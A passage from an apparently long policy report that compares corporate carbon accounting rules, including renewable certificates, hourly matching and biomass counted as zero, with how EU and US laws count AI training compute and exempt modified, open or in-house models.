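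Under the Protocol, a company that sells a significant business is supposed to remove that business's emissions from the starting year too, so that the sale does not count as progress towards a target. But the company's current total still falls, and anyone who compares it with last year's published figure or with a competitor's may mistake the sale for a reduction. Timing can also temporarily lower a total. Microsoft reflects a sale in the year it happens but includes an acquired business only from the year after the deal closes. It has revised its earlier figures to include the games company Activision Blizzard.

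### When a contract adds a power plant

A good argument for market-based accounting is that it gives companies more reason to pay for clean power than location-based reporting alone would. Under the location-based method, a company that helps to finance a new wind farm gets almost no credit, because its reported emissions depend on the average for the whole grid. A neighbour that does nothing benefits just as much from the cleaner average.

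The argument is strongest for power purchase agreements, in which a company commits to buying electricity and certificates from a particular generator, often for ten years or more. A developer can borrow against this guaranteed income. For that reason, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues treated these contracts as effective, though they relied on earlier research and did not test individual wind farms.

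Technology companies differ in how much they rely on unbundled certificates, the weakest kind. In 2023, these certificates covered 58% of Amazon's energy use and 53% of Microsoft's, but only 6% of Meta's and none of Google's, according to *Financial Times* figures that Patterson cites. Meta's near-zero total therefore depended on them much less than a reader might assume from the total alone.

Even a long contract does not prove that a plant is additional, since its developer might have found another buyer. The same problem weakened offset credits for Indian wind farms, and it may be getting worse. Meta's executives say long queues for permits and grid connections are holding up clean energy projects. If connections are scarcer than willing buyers, one company's contract may mainly displace another's. New plants also take time to build, and S&P Global (2026) found that about half of Microsoft's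 contracted carbon-free capacity was still in planning.

### The dispute over new rules

The organisation behind the Protocol is now revising its scope 2 rules. It opened a public consultation on 20 October 2025, according to the UK's Financial Reporting Council, and proposed two main restrictions on market-based claims:

- **Hourly matching:** a certificate must come from the hour in which the company used the electricity. At present, a company can use a certificate from June to cover consumption in December.
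- **Deliverability:** the generator must be on a grid that could supply the buyer. According to the law firm Linklaters, a company could support a claim with evidence of transmission capacity between neighbouring grids or of physical delivery.

GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* also describes concessions, including exemptions for smaller organisations, special treatment for existing contracts and a phased introduction over several years. Companies without hourly meter readings could use standard load profiles, which estimate how consumption varies over the day.

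Patterson puts Google's 2023 emissions at 366 kilograms per megawatt-hour by the location-based method, 135 under the current market-based rules and 212 with local, hourly matching. Local, hourly matching would therefore remove about a third of the reduction that Google could claim under the current rules. Google had bought no unbundled certificates, so companies that depend on them could lose more.

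Hourly matching would make certificates scarce at night and in calm weather, which would reward companies that pay for batteries or for plants that run around the clock. Patterson cites several academic studies in which local, hourly matching makes the wider grid decarbonise faster. But neither the local nor the hourly restriction requires the plant to be new, so an old dam on the same grid as the company could still supply certificates for the hours it needs.

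In 2024 Latitude Media reported that Google and Microsoft favoured hourly matching, while Amazon and Meta preferred an "emissions-first" approach, which directs money to wherever it would cut emissions most. The case for the emissions-first approach is sound, since a solar farm usually displaces more carbon on a coal-heavy grid than on a clean one. But GeekWire reports that an Amazon employee group accuses the company of pressing standard-setters for weaker rules.

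The GHG Protocol's Scope 2 consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, according to STX Group's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 revision* (2026). Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy and be hard to administer and audit, and many wanted it to be optional. Non-profits and academics were about evenly split. The Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, nevertheless said that the largest group of respondents wanted a more rigorous standard, though they disagreed about its form.

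The Protocol is also reconsidering a separate "consequential" report, in which companies could claim credit for clean power or storage on fossil-heavy grids where they have no operations. This would suit the emissions-first camp but would bring the baseline problem of offset credits into company reporting. Keeping these claims out of the inventory would at least stop companies from subtracting them from their own emissions.

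The working group was due to start reconciling the comments in September 2026. *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (Argus Media, 2026) reported plans for a second consultation later in the year and a final standard in 2027. The SBTi has made hourly matching optional for now, but its new rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely they match their consumption hour by hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). Such a company could still advertise 100% renewable electricity over the year, but it would also have to publish the hourly result.

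## What counts as training compute

A developer calculating its training compute has to decide which activities to count, much as a company does with its carbon scopes, and how to estimate the compute they used. The two standard estimation methods usually agree to within a factor of two, but counting different activities can produce totals several times apart, which is enough to move a model across a legal threshold.

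### Two ways to estimate the total

The architecture method starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, which brings the total to six. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

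6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues compare this figure with a fuller calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts. The fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The short formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those active parameters should go into the formula.

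The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is always well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a small language model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and the Commission assumed 50% utilisation:

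370,000 × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Unlike the developer, an outsider has to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues give the usual range as 20% to 60%, which would put this model's training compute between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

For 23 models with enough published detail to use both methods, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates. The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

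### Where the rules draw the line

The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Its guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The definition in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists no exceptions. It mentions only the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" by the developer. New York's amended law uses the same wording, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, a body that large AI developers set up, gives the industry's own recommendations in its *Issue Brief*.

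| Activity | European Commission | California and New York | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and discarded runs | Left out | Not mentioned | Discarded versions left out |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted, except the training of separate reward models | Counted | Not mentioned |
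| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counted, even after release | Counted | No counting rule; only the best variant reported in each period |
| Safety-only work | Safety training counted, testing left out | No exemption for safety training; testing not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Experiments and discarded runs can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the final run as the last step in a long process of exploration that includes models the company never releases. The Commission does not count compute used for work that improves a model only through what human researchers learn from it. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare such work to the earlier research that every new model builds on.

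Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the operations used to generate all 100. But if a data generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, the Commission doesn't count those operations. It also exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Taken literally, this exemption would also cover data that the developer had generated and then published.

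In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission counts the operations a teacher performs while generating private training data, but not those that went into training the teacher. The first version of New York's law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, however little compute the student used. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities". The amended law dropped this clause. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data and reward models as uses of compute that improve a model but that existing measures don't count.

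In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than the adjustments. For AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, Erben and colleagues estimated that choosing each practice move took 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took 10^11. Counting only the adjustments would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The Commission's general rule and California's wording both seem broad enough to include the attempts, though neither mentions them.

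Later fine-tuning usually takes much less compute than the original training. Erben and colleagues estimate that one main stage of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much. But the European Commission treats everything the same developer does to a model, from the start of its main training run onwards, as part of one lifecycle. A model could therefore cross 10^25 operations after it is already on sale, and developers are expected to monitor for this. A separate rule applies when a different company modifies the model.

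The rules also differ on combined models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations. The Commission would add up the compute for all ten, giving 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, because the combination does not necessarily gain new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

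### One model, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The developer then uses the teacher to generate 4 trillion tokens of text and keeps the best quarter as private training data. Generating each token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction, so this step takes 3.2 × 10^24 operations. Finally, the developer trains a student model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the text it kept, and improves the student with reinforcement learning.

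| Operations (× 10^24) | Student's own training | EU guidelines | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's main training run | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Student's reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Teacher writes training text | – | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Experiments and discarded runs | – | – | 6.0 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 36.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 10.7 | 52.7 |
| Above 10^25? | No | Yes | Yes |

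The broadest total is seven times the narrowest, although every column describes the same student model. Few measurement errors are that large, so a developer well above a threshold has more to gain from choosing which compute to count than from estimating it low.

In the middle column, the student is only 7% above the threshold. If the developer published the teacher's text, a literal reading of the exemption would bring the total down to 7.5 × 10^24. An honest estimate could also fall below the threshold, since a reported total of 8.3 × 10^24 would still be within the permitted 30% margin of error.

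The teacher itself is above 10^25, so the EU's extra duties apply to it if the developer offers it in Europe. A developer that kept the teacher for internal use and sold only the student might avoid those duties for both models, unless the Commission designated the student individually. California's law is harder to avoid this way because it covers anyone who has trained a model above 10^26, whether or not they released it. But the developer would still not have to publish a transparency report for a student below that threshold.

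### Seven principles for a broader count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, set out seven principles for closing such gaps:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that a developer incurs on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out resources that were already openly available.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
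4. Accept reasonable estimates where precise figures are unobtainable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger duties.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

To guard against the publishing trick, regulators applying the second principle could still count anything the developer itself had released shortly before it began work on the model, for instance within the previous six months. The sixth principle is meant to catch developers who swap human-written data, which is expensive but needs no compute, for machine-written data, which is cheap but needs a lot, or the reverse. New York's first version also used both compute and cost, but a model counted as frontier only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. The cost test therefore narrowed the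 law's reach, whereas Casper and colleagues want a second test to widen it.

Their main complaint about the Frontier Model Forum is that its guidance would let developers leave out much of the compute they use. The guidance counts only models trained together from end to end, lets the method of calculation depend on context, and excludes discarded branches. It also excludes recomputation, in which chips repeat earlier calculations to save memory. Repeating every prediction step would raise the six operations per parameter to eight, so excluding recomputation can leave out up to a quarter of the operations the chips performed. But recomputation adds nothing to a model's abilities, and the Commission excludes it too. The objection is stronger for distillation, which the guidance doesn't address, so a developer can leave out the compute of a teacher model that contributed a great deal.

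Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. They say this made the project look far cheaper than it was, but the omission of R1 alone may not justify "far". R1 was built on V3's own base model, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went on training after that stage. On those figures, including R1's additional training would raise V3's compute by roughly a quarter. Experiments and failed runs could have added much more, but their cost is unknown. The omission also concerned a publicised price, on which no legal duty depended.

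Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The Forum represents companies that would be regulated under the thresholds, while Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and funded the other two. Casper and colleagues also credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version leaves out the training of those models.

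### The case against counting everything

A compute threshold is meant to identify capable models, but the total compute spent on a project can be a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. If a developer distils ten small models from one teacher and each is assigned the teacher's full total, a model small enough to run on a phone could count as a frontier model. Dividing the teacher's compute by ten would avoid counting it ten times, but each student's total would then fall whenever the developer made another. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a student's ability comes from the compute spent on its teacher. A student's total is therefore too low if it leaves out the teacher's compute and usually too high if it includes all of it.

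The necessary figures may not exist either. Erben and colleagues describe a public training dataset built with 17 different models, many of them closed models whose compute was never disclosed. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute behind purchased services from their price. This is workable but imprecise. A broad count also requires developers to keep records of many small activities. Erben and colleagues would not require detailed records of items that together make up less than 20% of the total, and the Forum would allow approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that strict accounting adds regulatory burden and could expose sensitive information.

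Safety work is the hardest item to settle on principle. If safety training counts, a developer just below a threshold has a reason to do less of it. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt it if the developer can satisfy an auditor that it did not also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues oppose any exemption because gains in safety and capability are hard to separate, and some safety techniques improve capabilities. In practice, the exemption would seldom move a model across a threshold. Safety training is a small part of the total if the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B is typical, and the Commission already leaves out testing. Developers therefore seem to have little incentive to skimp on safety training, while a broad exemption would encourage them to relabel other training as safety work.

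### What outsiders can check

Developers rarely publish their training compute, and those that do seldom explain how they estimated it. The public learns little more under the new laws. A developer above the EU threshold must give the European Commission its estimate to two significant figures and describe the method, but the Commission keeps confidential business information private. The report that California requires must list a model's languages and intended uses but need not include its compute. A developer that estimates its own model is below the EU threshold does not have to notify anyone, so the borderline cases are the least visible. The Commission can still ask for the figures, because the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model's training compute.

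A regulator with both estimates can compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules, but they note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. This check would catch gross understatement but miss much of the understatement between twofold and tenfold. Electricity use gives a third estimate, and records from the company that rents out the chips give a fourth.

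None of these checks settles a dispute about the boundary. Chip records might confirm that the developer in the example used 5 × 10^25 operations over a year, but they wouldn't show which operations went into the teacher, the student or a failed experiment. A regulator needs the developer's own records of each job to determine that. An itemised report like the one Casper and colleagues propose would help even under a narrow legal definition, because the regulator could see what the developer had left out and recalculate the total.

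Regulators can also use test scores to check reported compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform much better than their reported compute would predict. But a distilled model is likely to outperform that prediction even if its developer followed the counting rules exactly.

Neither Casper's team nor Erben's reports a developer choosing a count to avoid a legal duty. Erben and colleagues also saw no evidence that developers would commonly combine models to hide compute. Both studies date from 2025, before the Commission could fine anyone, so developers had less reason to try. If one has done so since, the public would probably not know, because companies can keep the total, the method and the excluded items private.

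## Biomass counted as zero, and exemptions in AI law

Some emissions are left out of one account because another account should already include them. The largest example is carbon dioxide from burning wood. A power station that burns wood pellets emits at least as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a comparable coal plant, but official energy accounts record these emissions as zero. This was originally a sound way to avoid counting the same carbon twice, but it became an error when governments copied it into laws that had no other account to include the carbon. Several AI rules also count a company's contribution as zero, usually because someone else is already responsible for the model.

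### One tree, two accounts

National inventories have separate sections for energy and land. When loggers fell a tree, the land section records the carbon the forest loses. If the energy section recorded that carbon again when a power station burned the wood, the inventory would count it twice. Countries therefore leave this carbon dioxide out of the energy total and list it only as a memo item, as *Frequently Asked Questions* from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, explains. Methane and nitrous oxide from burning the wood still count as energy emissions, as do emissions from the fuel used to process and transport it.

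Suppose a power station burns wood and releases 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide into the atmosphere. That amount is the same in every row of this table.

| Million tonnes | Land account | Energy account | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accounts record the carbon | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IPCC convention | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same zero in a scheme that leaves out land | – | 0 | 0 |

The IPCC warns against treating the zero as a conclusion about "the sustainability, or carbon neutrality of bioenergy". It adds that its guidelines offer no method for assessing the full bioenergy emissions of a single industry. In *IPCC on biomass power generation carbon accounting*, however, Drax, which runs Britain's largest wood-burning power station, describes the zero as "ie carbon neutral" in the energy sector. Drax is right that a second entry would count the emissions twice, but that doesn't make the wood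 carbon neutral.

### How the second account went missing

In 2009 the Princeton researcher Timothy Searchinger and twelve co-authors described the flaw in the journal *Science*. The Kyoto Protocol limited energy emissions in developed countries but put no limit on land use in developing ones, and special rules for forest management let developed countries cancel out their own land emissions. The EU's emissions trading system covered power stations and factories but not forests, and its founding directive set the emission factor for biomass at zero. A climate bill that passed the US House of Representatives in 2009 but never became law had the same gap. Under all three, a power company that replaced coal with wood from a cleared forest could claim a 100% cut in emissions from that fuel.

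Trade widened the gap. If a company clears forest in South-East Asia to grow palm oil and a European driver burns the resulting biodiesel, the convention still works as long as the Asian country reports the lost forest. But if that country has no binding target for its land, the loss appears in its inventory and nobody has to make up for it. Even countries with targets could weaken them. In Kyoto's second period, from 2013 to 2020, a government could include a planned increase in logging in its forest baseline, so the extra felling did not count against it.

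Searchinger and colleagues cited two forecasts. In one, a strict global limit on carbon dioxide that counted biomass emissions as zero would lead farmers to replace virtually all the world's natural forests and savannahs with energy crops by 2065. The clearing would release up to 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as all human activity emitted when the paper was written. In the other, energy crops would displace 59% of natural forest cover. No government has imposed a limit that strict, so neither forecast has been tested, but they show how strong the incentive to clear land could become as carbon prices rise.

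The proposed remedy was to count carbon dioxide at the chimney, whatever the fuel, and give credit only for additional carbon, such as extra plant growth or waste that would soon have rotted. Opponents reply that a country felling its forests for export would then report no emissions from the felling and have less reason to protect them. They would keep counting biomass as zero at the chimney and bring all land under the same limits as energy. Either remedy could work if every country adopted it. The present system fails because it limits energy fully but land only partly, which leaves some carbon under neither limit.

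### Carbon debt

Counting the emissions from the chimney would not settle how much harm burning wood does, because forests can grow back and reabsorb carbon. Critics of wood fuel call the initial extra emissions a carbon debt, which shrinks as the forest regrows. The payback time is how long it takes until the atmosphere holds no more carbon dioxide than if the power station had burned coal.

Sterman, Siegel and Rooney-Varga (2018), in *Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?*, give the figures needed for a rough calculation. Wood contains about 0.027 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule of energy, and coal about 0.025. They assume that power stations turn 25% of the energy in wood into electricity and 35% of the energy in coal. Processing uses up another 27% of the wood's energy, largely for drying, and 11% of the coal's. For each gigajoule of electricity:

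wood: 0.027 ÷ (0.25 × 0.73) = 0.148 tonnes of carbon

coal: 0.025 ÷ (0.35 × 0.89) = 0.080 tonnes of carbon

carbon debt: 0.148 − 0.080 = 0.068 tonnes of carbon

The forest has to regain 0.068 of the 0.148 tonnes, or 46%, before wood's net emissions fall to the level of coal's. If the forest regains all the carbon at a steady pace over 100 years, that takes 46 years. After that, wood's net emissions fall further below coal's.

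Sterman and colleagues used a model that also tracks carbon in soil and dead wood. An oak and hickory forest in the south-central United States repaid its carbon debt in 52 years if loggers thinned a quarter of the biomass, and in 82 years if they felled nearly everything. The second figure is higher partly because the soil keeps losing carbon for decades after a clear-cut. Across forest types, payback after a clear-cut took 44 to 104 years.

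Planting faster-growing trees did not necessarily help. When the model replaced the oak and hickory with a pine plantation that was never harvested, carbon dioxide fell faster for about 20 years. But the pines eventually held only about 131 tonnes of carbon per hectare, compared with 211 in the original forest, so they never reabsorbed all the carbon released by the original harvest. Growth in the industry also delays recovery, because new harvests release carbon faster than regrowing forests reabsorb it. In a scenario where American pellet use grew until 2050 and then levelled off, carbon dioxide stayed above its starting level for another 144 years.

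These results depend heavily on the 25% efficiency. Drax's power station emitted on average 0.94 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour from 2020 to 2025, according to Ember's *UK's largest emitter Drax reports record emissions in 2025* (2026). If its pellets have the carbon content that Sterman and colleagues assume, the plant's efficiency is about 38%, similar to a coal plant's. Using 35% for both fuels in the rough calculation reduces the debt to 0.025 tonnes and the payback time to 24 years. The published payback times are therefore probably too long for a large converted coal plant that replaces coal.

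But Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, so wood there now competes with gas, wind and solar power. Ember gives an average of 0.48 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for gas, about half of Drax's figure. Excluding both fuels' supply chains, regrowth would have to absorb roughly half the carbon released by burning wood to bring its emissions down to those of gas.

### The case for wood fuel

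Prisley, Gaudreault and colleagues (2018), in *Comment on ‘Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?’*, called many of the model's assumptions unrealistic. Many forest scientists share the objection.

Whether harvesting wood creates a carbon debt depends partly on the size of the area counted. Suppose a forest has 50 equal plots, and each year loggers fell the oldest plot and replant it. Growth on the other 49 replaces the carbon lost, so the forest holds a constant amount. A debt appears only if the calculation follows a single plot and starts on the day of felling. If it starts at planting, the plot absorbs the carbon first and releases it later. A forest can also store more carbon while supplying more wood. Sweden's forests hold about twice as much timber as a century ago, although the annual harvest has grown too.

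The type of wood also matters. Sawlogs sell for far more than fuel, so landowners seldom fell mature forests for energy alone. Pellet mills buy sawdust, branches, crooked stems and thinnings, much of which would otherwise rot or burn on site. Burning a branch that would have rotted within ten years releases its carbon only a few years sooner. Whole logs made up only about a fifth of the material in US wood pellets in 2018, and some of those logs were small stems from thinning.

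Fuel sales may also keep land forested, because a landowner who can sell thinnings has more reason to replant and less reason to sell to a housing developer. If the land would otherwise be built on, the managed forest should be compared with built-up land, not with an untouched forest.

Sterman, Siegel and Rooney-Varga (2018), in *Reply to comment on ‘Does replacing coal with wood lower CO2 emissions?’*, tested some of these points. If loggers cut the oak and hickory forest while it was still growing, at 75% of its mature biomass, the carbon debt lasted 95 years instead of 82, because felling also prevented further growth. They accepted that their original pine scenario was unrealistic and added regular thinning and a 30-year harvest cycle. The debt relative to coal then took about 70 years to clear permanently, and the debt relative to gas remained after 120 years. For existing plantations,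 the debt lasted only 4 to 12 years, but these already supply other buyers, so a growing pellet industry would need new ones. They also argue that residues are too limited to meet the projected demand.

The argument about markets is harder to settle. Sterman and colleagues point out that higher prices could lead landowners to cut existing trees sooner, well before any new forest matures. But their model does not include markets, and they say Prisley and colleagues offered no calculation either.

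Most of the dispute is about what would have happened to the land without the pellet buyer, which is the same baseline problem that offset credits have. The evidence supports burning sawdust and residues that would soon rot, but it is much weaker for new harvests from natural forests. Both count as zero in the energy account, so a power company gains nothing there by choosing sawdust and residues.

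### Drax and the rules on sustainable wood

Drax's power station in Yorkshire burned 7.5 million tonnes of wood in 2025 and emitted 14.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Ember, a think tank that wants Britain to phase out wood-fired power. This was more than four times as much as the country's next-largest emitter. The plant generated 5% of Britain's electricity and received £999 million in subsidies, or about £65 per megawatt-hour. It does not need emission allowances for the carbon dioxide from burning wood.

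Drax's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2026) gives the group's emissions as 35 tonnes per gigawatt-hour of electricity. The same report gives the station's chimney emissions as 14.1 million tonnes, the figure Ember uses. Dividing that by the station's output gives about 916 tonnes per gigawatt-hour, or 26 times as much. Two other large wood-burning plants, Lynemouth and Teesside, do not publish their chimney emissions, so Ember estimated them from the electricity the plants sold. Once a law sets a quantity to zero, companies have little reason to measure it, and outsiders find it harder to tell whether the zero is wrong.

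More than 99% of the wood the station burned between 2023 and 2025 was imported, and in 2025 the United States and Canada supplied 87%. Those two countries' land accounts should record the matching loss of forest carbon. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, so no target under that agreement now applies to American forests.

The British government has decided to subsidise less of this electricity. The current subsidies end in March 2027, and a new contract runs from April 2027 to March 2031. Drax now runs about two thirds of the time, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, but the new contract will support it for running at no more than 27% of capacity. The price per megawatt-hour will be higher. Pocklington, then the energy department's most senior official, put it at £113 in 2012 prices in a summary sent to Parliament, and Drax's *Low-carbon dispatchable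 CfD contract agreement* (2025) gives the final figure as £109.90. Ember expects the cost per household to fall from £13 to £6. It also expects annual emissions to fall to about 5.8 million tonnes, unless Drax runs without subsidy as well.

The government also raised the share of wood that must meet its sustainability criteria from 70% to 100%. However, in its *Final report*, the Subsidy Advice Unit, which reviews proposed British subsidies, asked officials for evidence to support their statement that sustainably sourced biomass is low-carbon.

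Since the EU revised its renewable energy and emissions trading laws in 2023, a plant can count carbon dioxide from biomass as zero only if the biomass meets the applicable sustainability criteria. Carbon dioxide from other wood counts like carbon dioxide from coal. For solid biomass, the criteria apply to plants with at least 7.5 megawatts of heat input. They rule out wood from primary and old-growth forests and require forests to regenerate after harvest. The country of origin must belong to the Paris Agreement and account for its land emissions. Otherwise, the supplier must show that forest managers in the sourcing area are maintaining the forests' carbon over the long term. American pellets can now qualify only this way. Member states may no longer subsidise energy from sawlogs, stumps or roots, and they may not offer new support to most plants that burn forest wood only for electricity.

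New plants must also show that their fuel emits at least 80% less than fossil fuel, but the official formula again counts the carbon dioxide from burning wood as zero. The test therefore mainly measures emissions from processing and transport, so a supplier could pass it with wood from a forest that needs 80 years to recover. The other criteria give some protection, but none sets a maximum payback time.

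### Modified models and the one-third rule

The nearest AI equivalent is the EU's treatment of companies that adapt somebody else's model. The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that developed the model. A hospital software firm might fine-tune that model on medical records and sell the result. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the firm becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses compute:

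modification compute ÷ original training compute > 1/3

If the firm cannot find or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A firm below the line normally has no duties as a model provider. A firm above it has to document only its own modification, unless the model carries systemic risk.

The reasoning resembles the IPCC's. The original provider has already documented and, where necessary, tested the model, so a second full set of duties would mostly repeat that work. Developers have published a very large number of adapted models, and few of these developers could run a serious safety evaluation. The rule seems sensible for a light adaptation of a model whose provider complies with the Act.

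The original developer's assessment can be missing, though. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a firm adapting an older model may be relying on an assessment that does not exist yet. A foreign developer might also release a model but exclude European users. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU, the Commission treats a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there as the model's provider. This closes a gap like the one in carbon accounting when wood is traded across borders.

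A harder case is an original model that falls just below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose its developer used 8 × 10^24 operations and a second company adds 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, more than the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the second company added only 30%, so on a plain reading of the criterion it is not a provider, and the first company never crossed the threshold. Similarly, if four companies in a row each add 30% to the version they received, the total compute nearly triples without any of them crossing the one-third limit. The Commission calls the criterion indicative and can designate individual models, so it could still act if it noticed such cases.

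The most serious weakness is that a modification can use little compute and still change a model a great deal. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, and the original provider may have judged the model safe because of those safeguards. Capabilities can change too, as they did with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. By the estimate mentioned earlier, building R1 from V3's base model took about a quarter of the compute used for V3. If a separate company had done that work, it would have produced one of the leading models of early 2025 and stayed below the one-third threshold.

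The one-third threshold also rises with the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, a third is 3.3 × 10^26, or 33 times the compute at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. A fixed second threshold would avoid this. Casper and colleagues point to the California bill vetoed in 2024, which had a separate threshold for further development of a covered model. A company that used 3 × 10^25 operations for this, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on duties of its own. Such a threshold would still miss the removal of safeguards, which takes little compute.

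Another option is to look at how a model behaves. Erben and colleagues warn that frequent updates make it increasingly difficult to tell new models from modified ones. Another study in the same series for the Commission proposes classifying a modified model as new based on changes in its behaviour. Such changes are closer to what regulators care about, but measuring them takes more work, because somebody has to test the model before knowing whether the rules apply.

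The Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold at first, so companies have had little reason to game it. Modifications that use little compute are the greater concern. Nobody has published a measure of how many are dangerous, and companies below the threshold do not have to report them, much as Lynemouth does not have to report its chimney emissions.

### Building on open models

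Casper and colleagues' principle that openly available resources should be left out of the compute count would create a wider exemption. If a company downloads an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and adds 10^24 of its own, its count would be 10^24.

Casper and colleagues give two reasons for leaving open models and datasets out of the compute total. Many are poorly documented, so the necessary figures are often impossible to find. They are also available to everyone, so a company that uses them gains no capability that others couldn't already get. The second reason is convincing for the open model itself but weaker for a model built on top of it, which can exceed what was already available because of compute that is no longer counted. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that modest further work on a highly capable model can substantially change what it can do, and they suggest that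 regulators may want separate rules for this.

The safeguard against the publishing trick covers only releases by the same developer, defined to include companies in a formal partnership. Two companies with only an informal understanding could still split a project, with one publishing the base model and the other finishing it.

The AI Act's own exemption for open-source models is much narrower. It frees providers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and frees foreign providers from appointing a representative in the EU. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude models whose providers charge for access, or whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict companies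 with very many users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, so models released under them would not qualify.

The open-source exemption mostly removes duties that openness partly fulfils, since a company that can download and inspect a model has less need for private documentation from its developer. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, which the published parameters do not reveal. The exemption also ends if a model poses systemic risk, whereas the rule that counted biomass emissions as zero at first had no such limit and covered forests cleared for fuel as well as sawdust. The main weakness is that systemic risk is usually determined by training compute, so an unusually capable open model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations keeps the exemption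 unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

### Models used only in-house

A developer may keep its most capable model in-house and use it to write code or train other models. It is disputed whether the AI Act applies to such a model. The Act's duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the market, which means supplying it to somebody else, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. On one reading, the developer therefore has no duties under the Act for a model it uses only internally, however much compute went into it.

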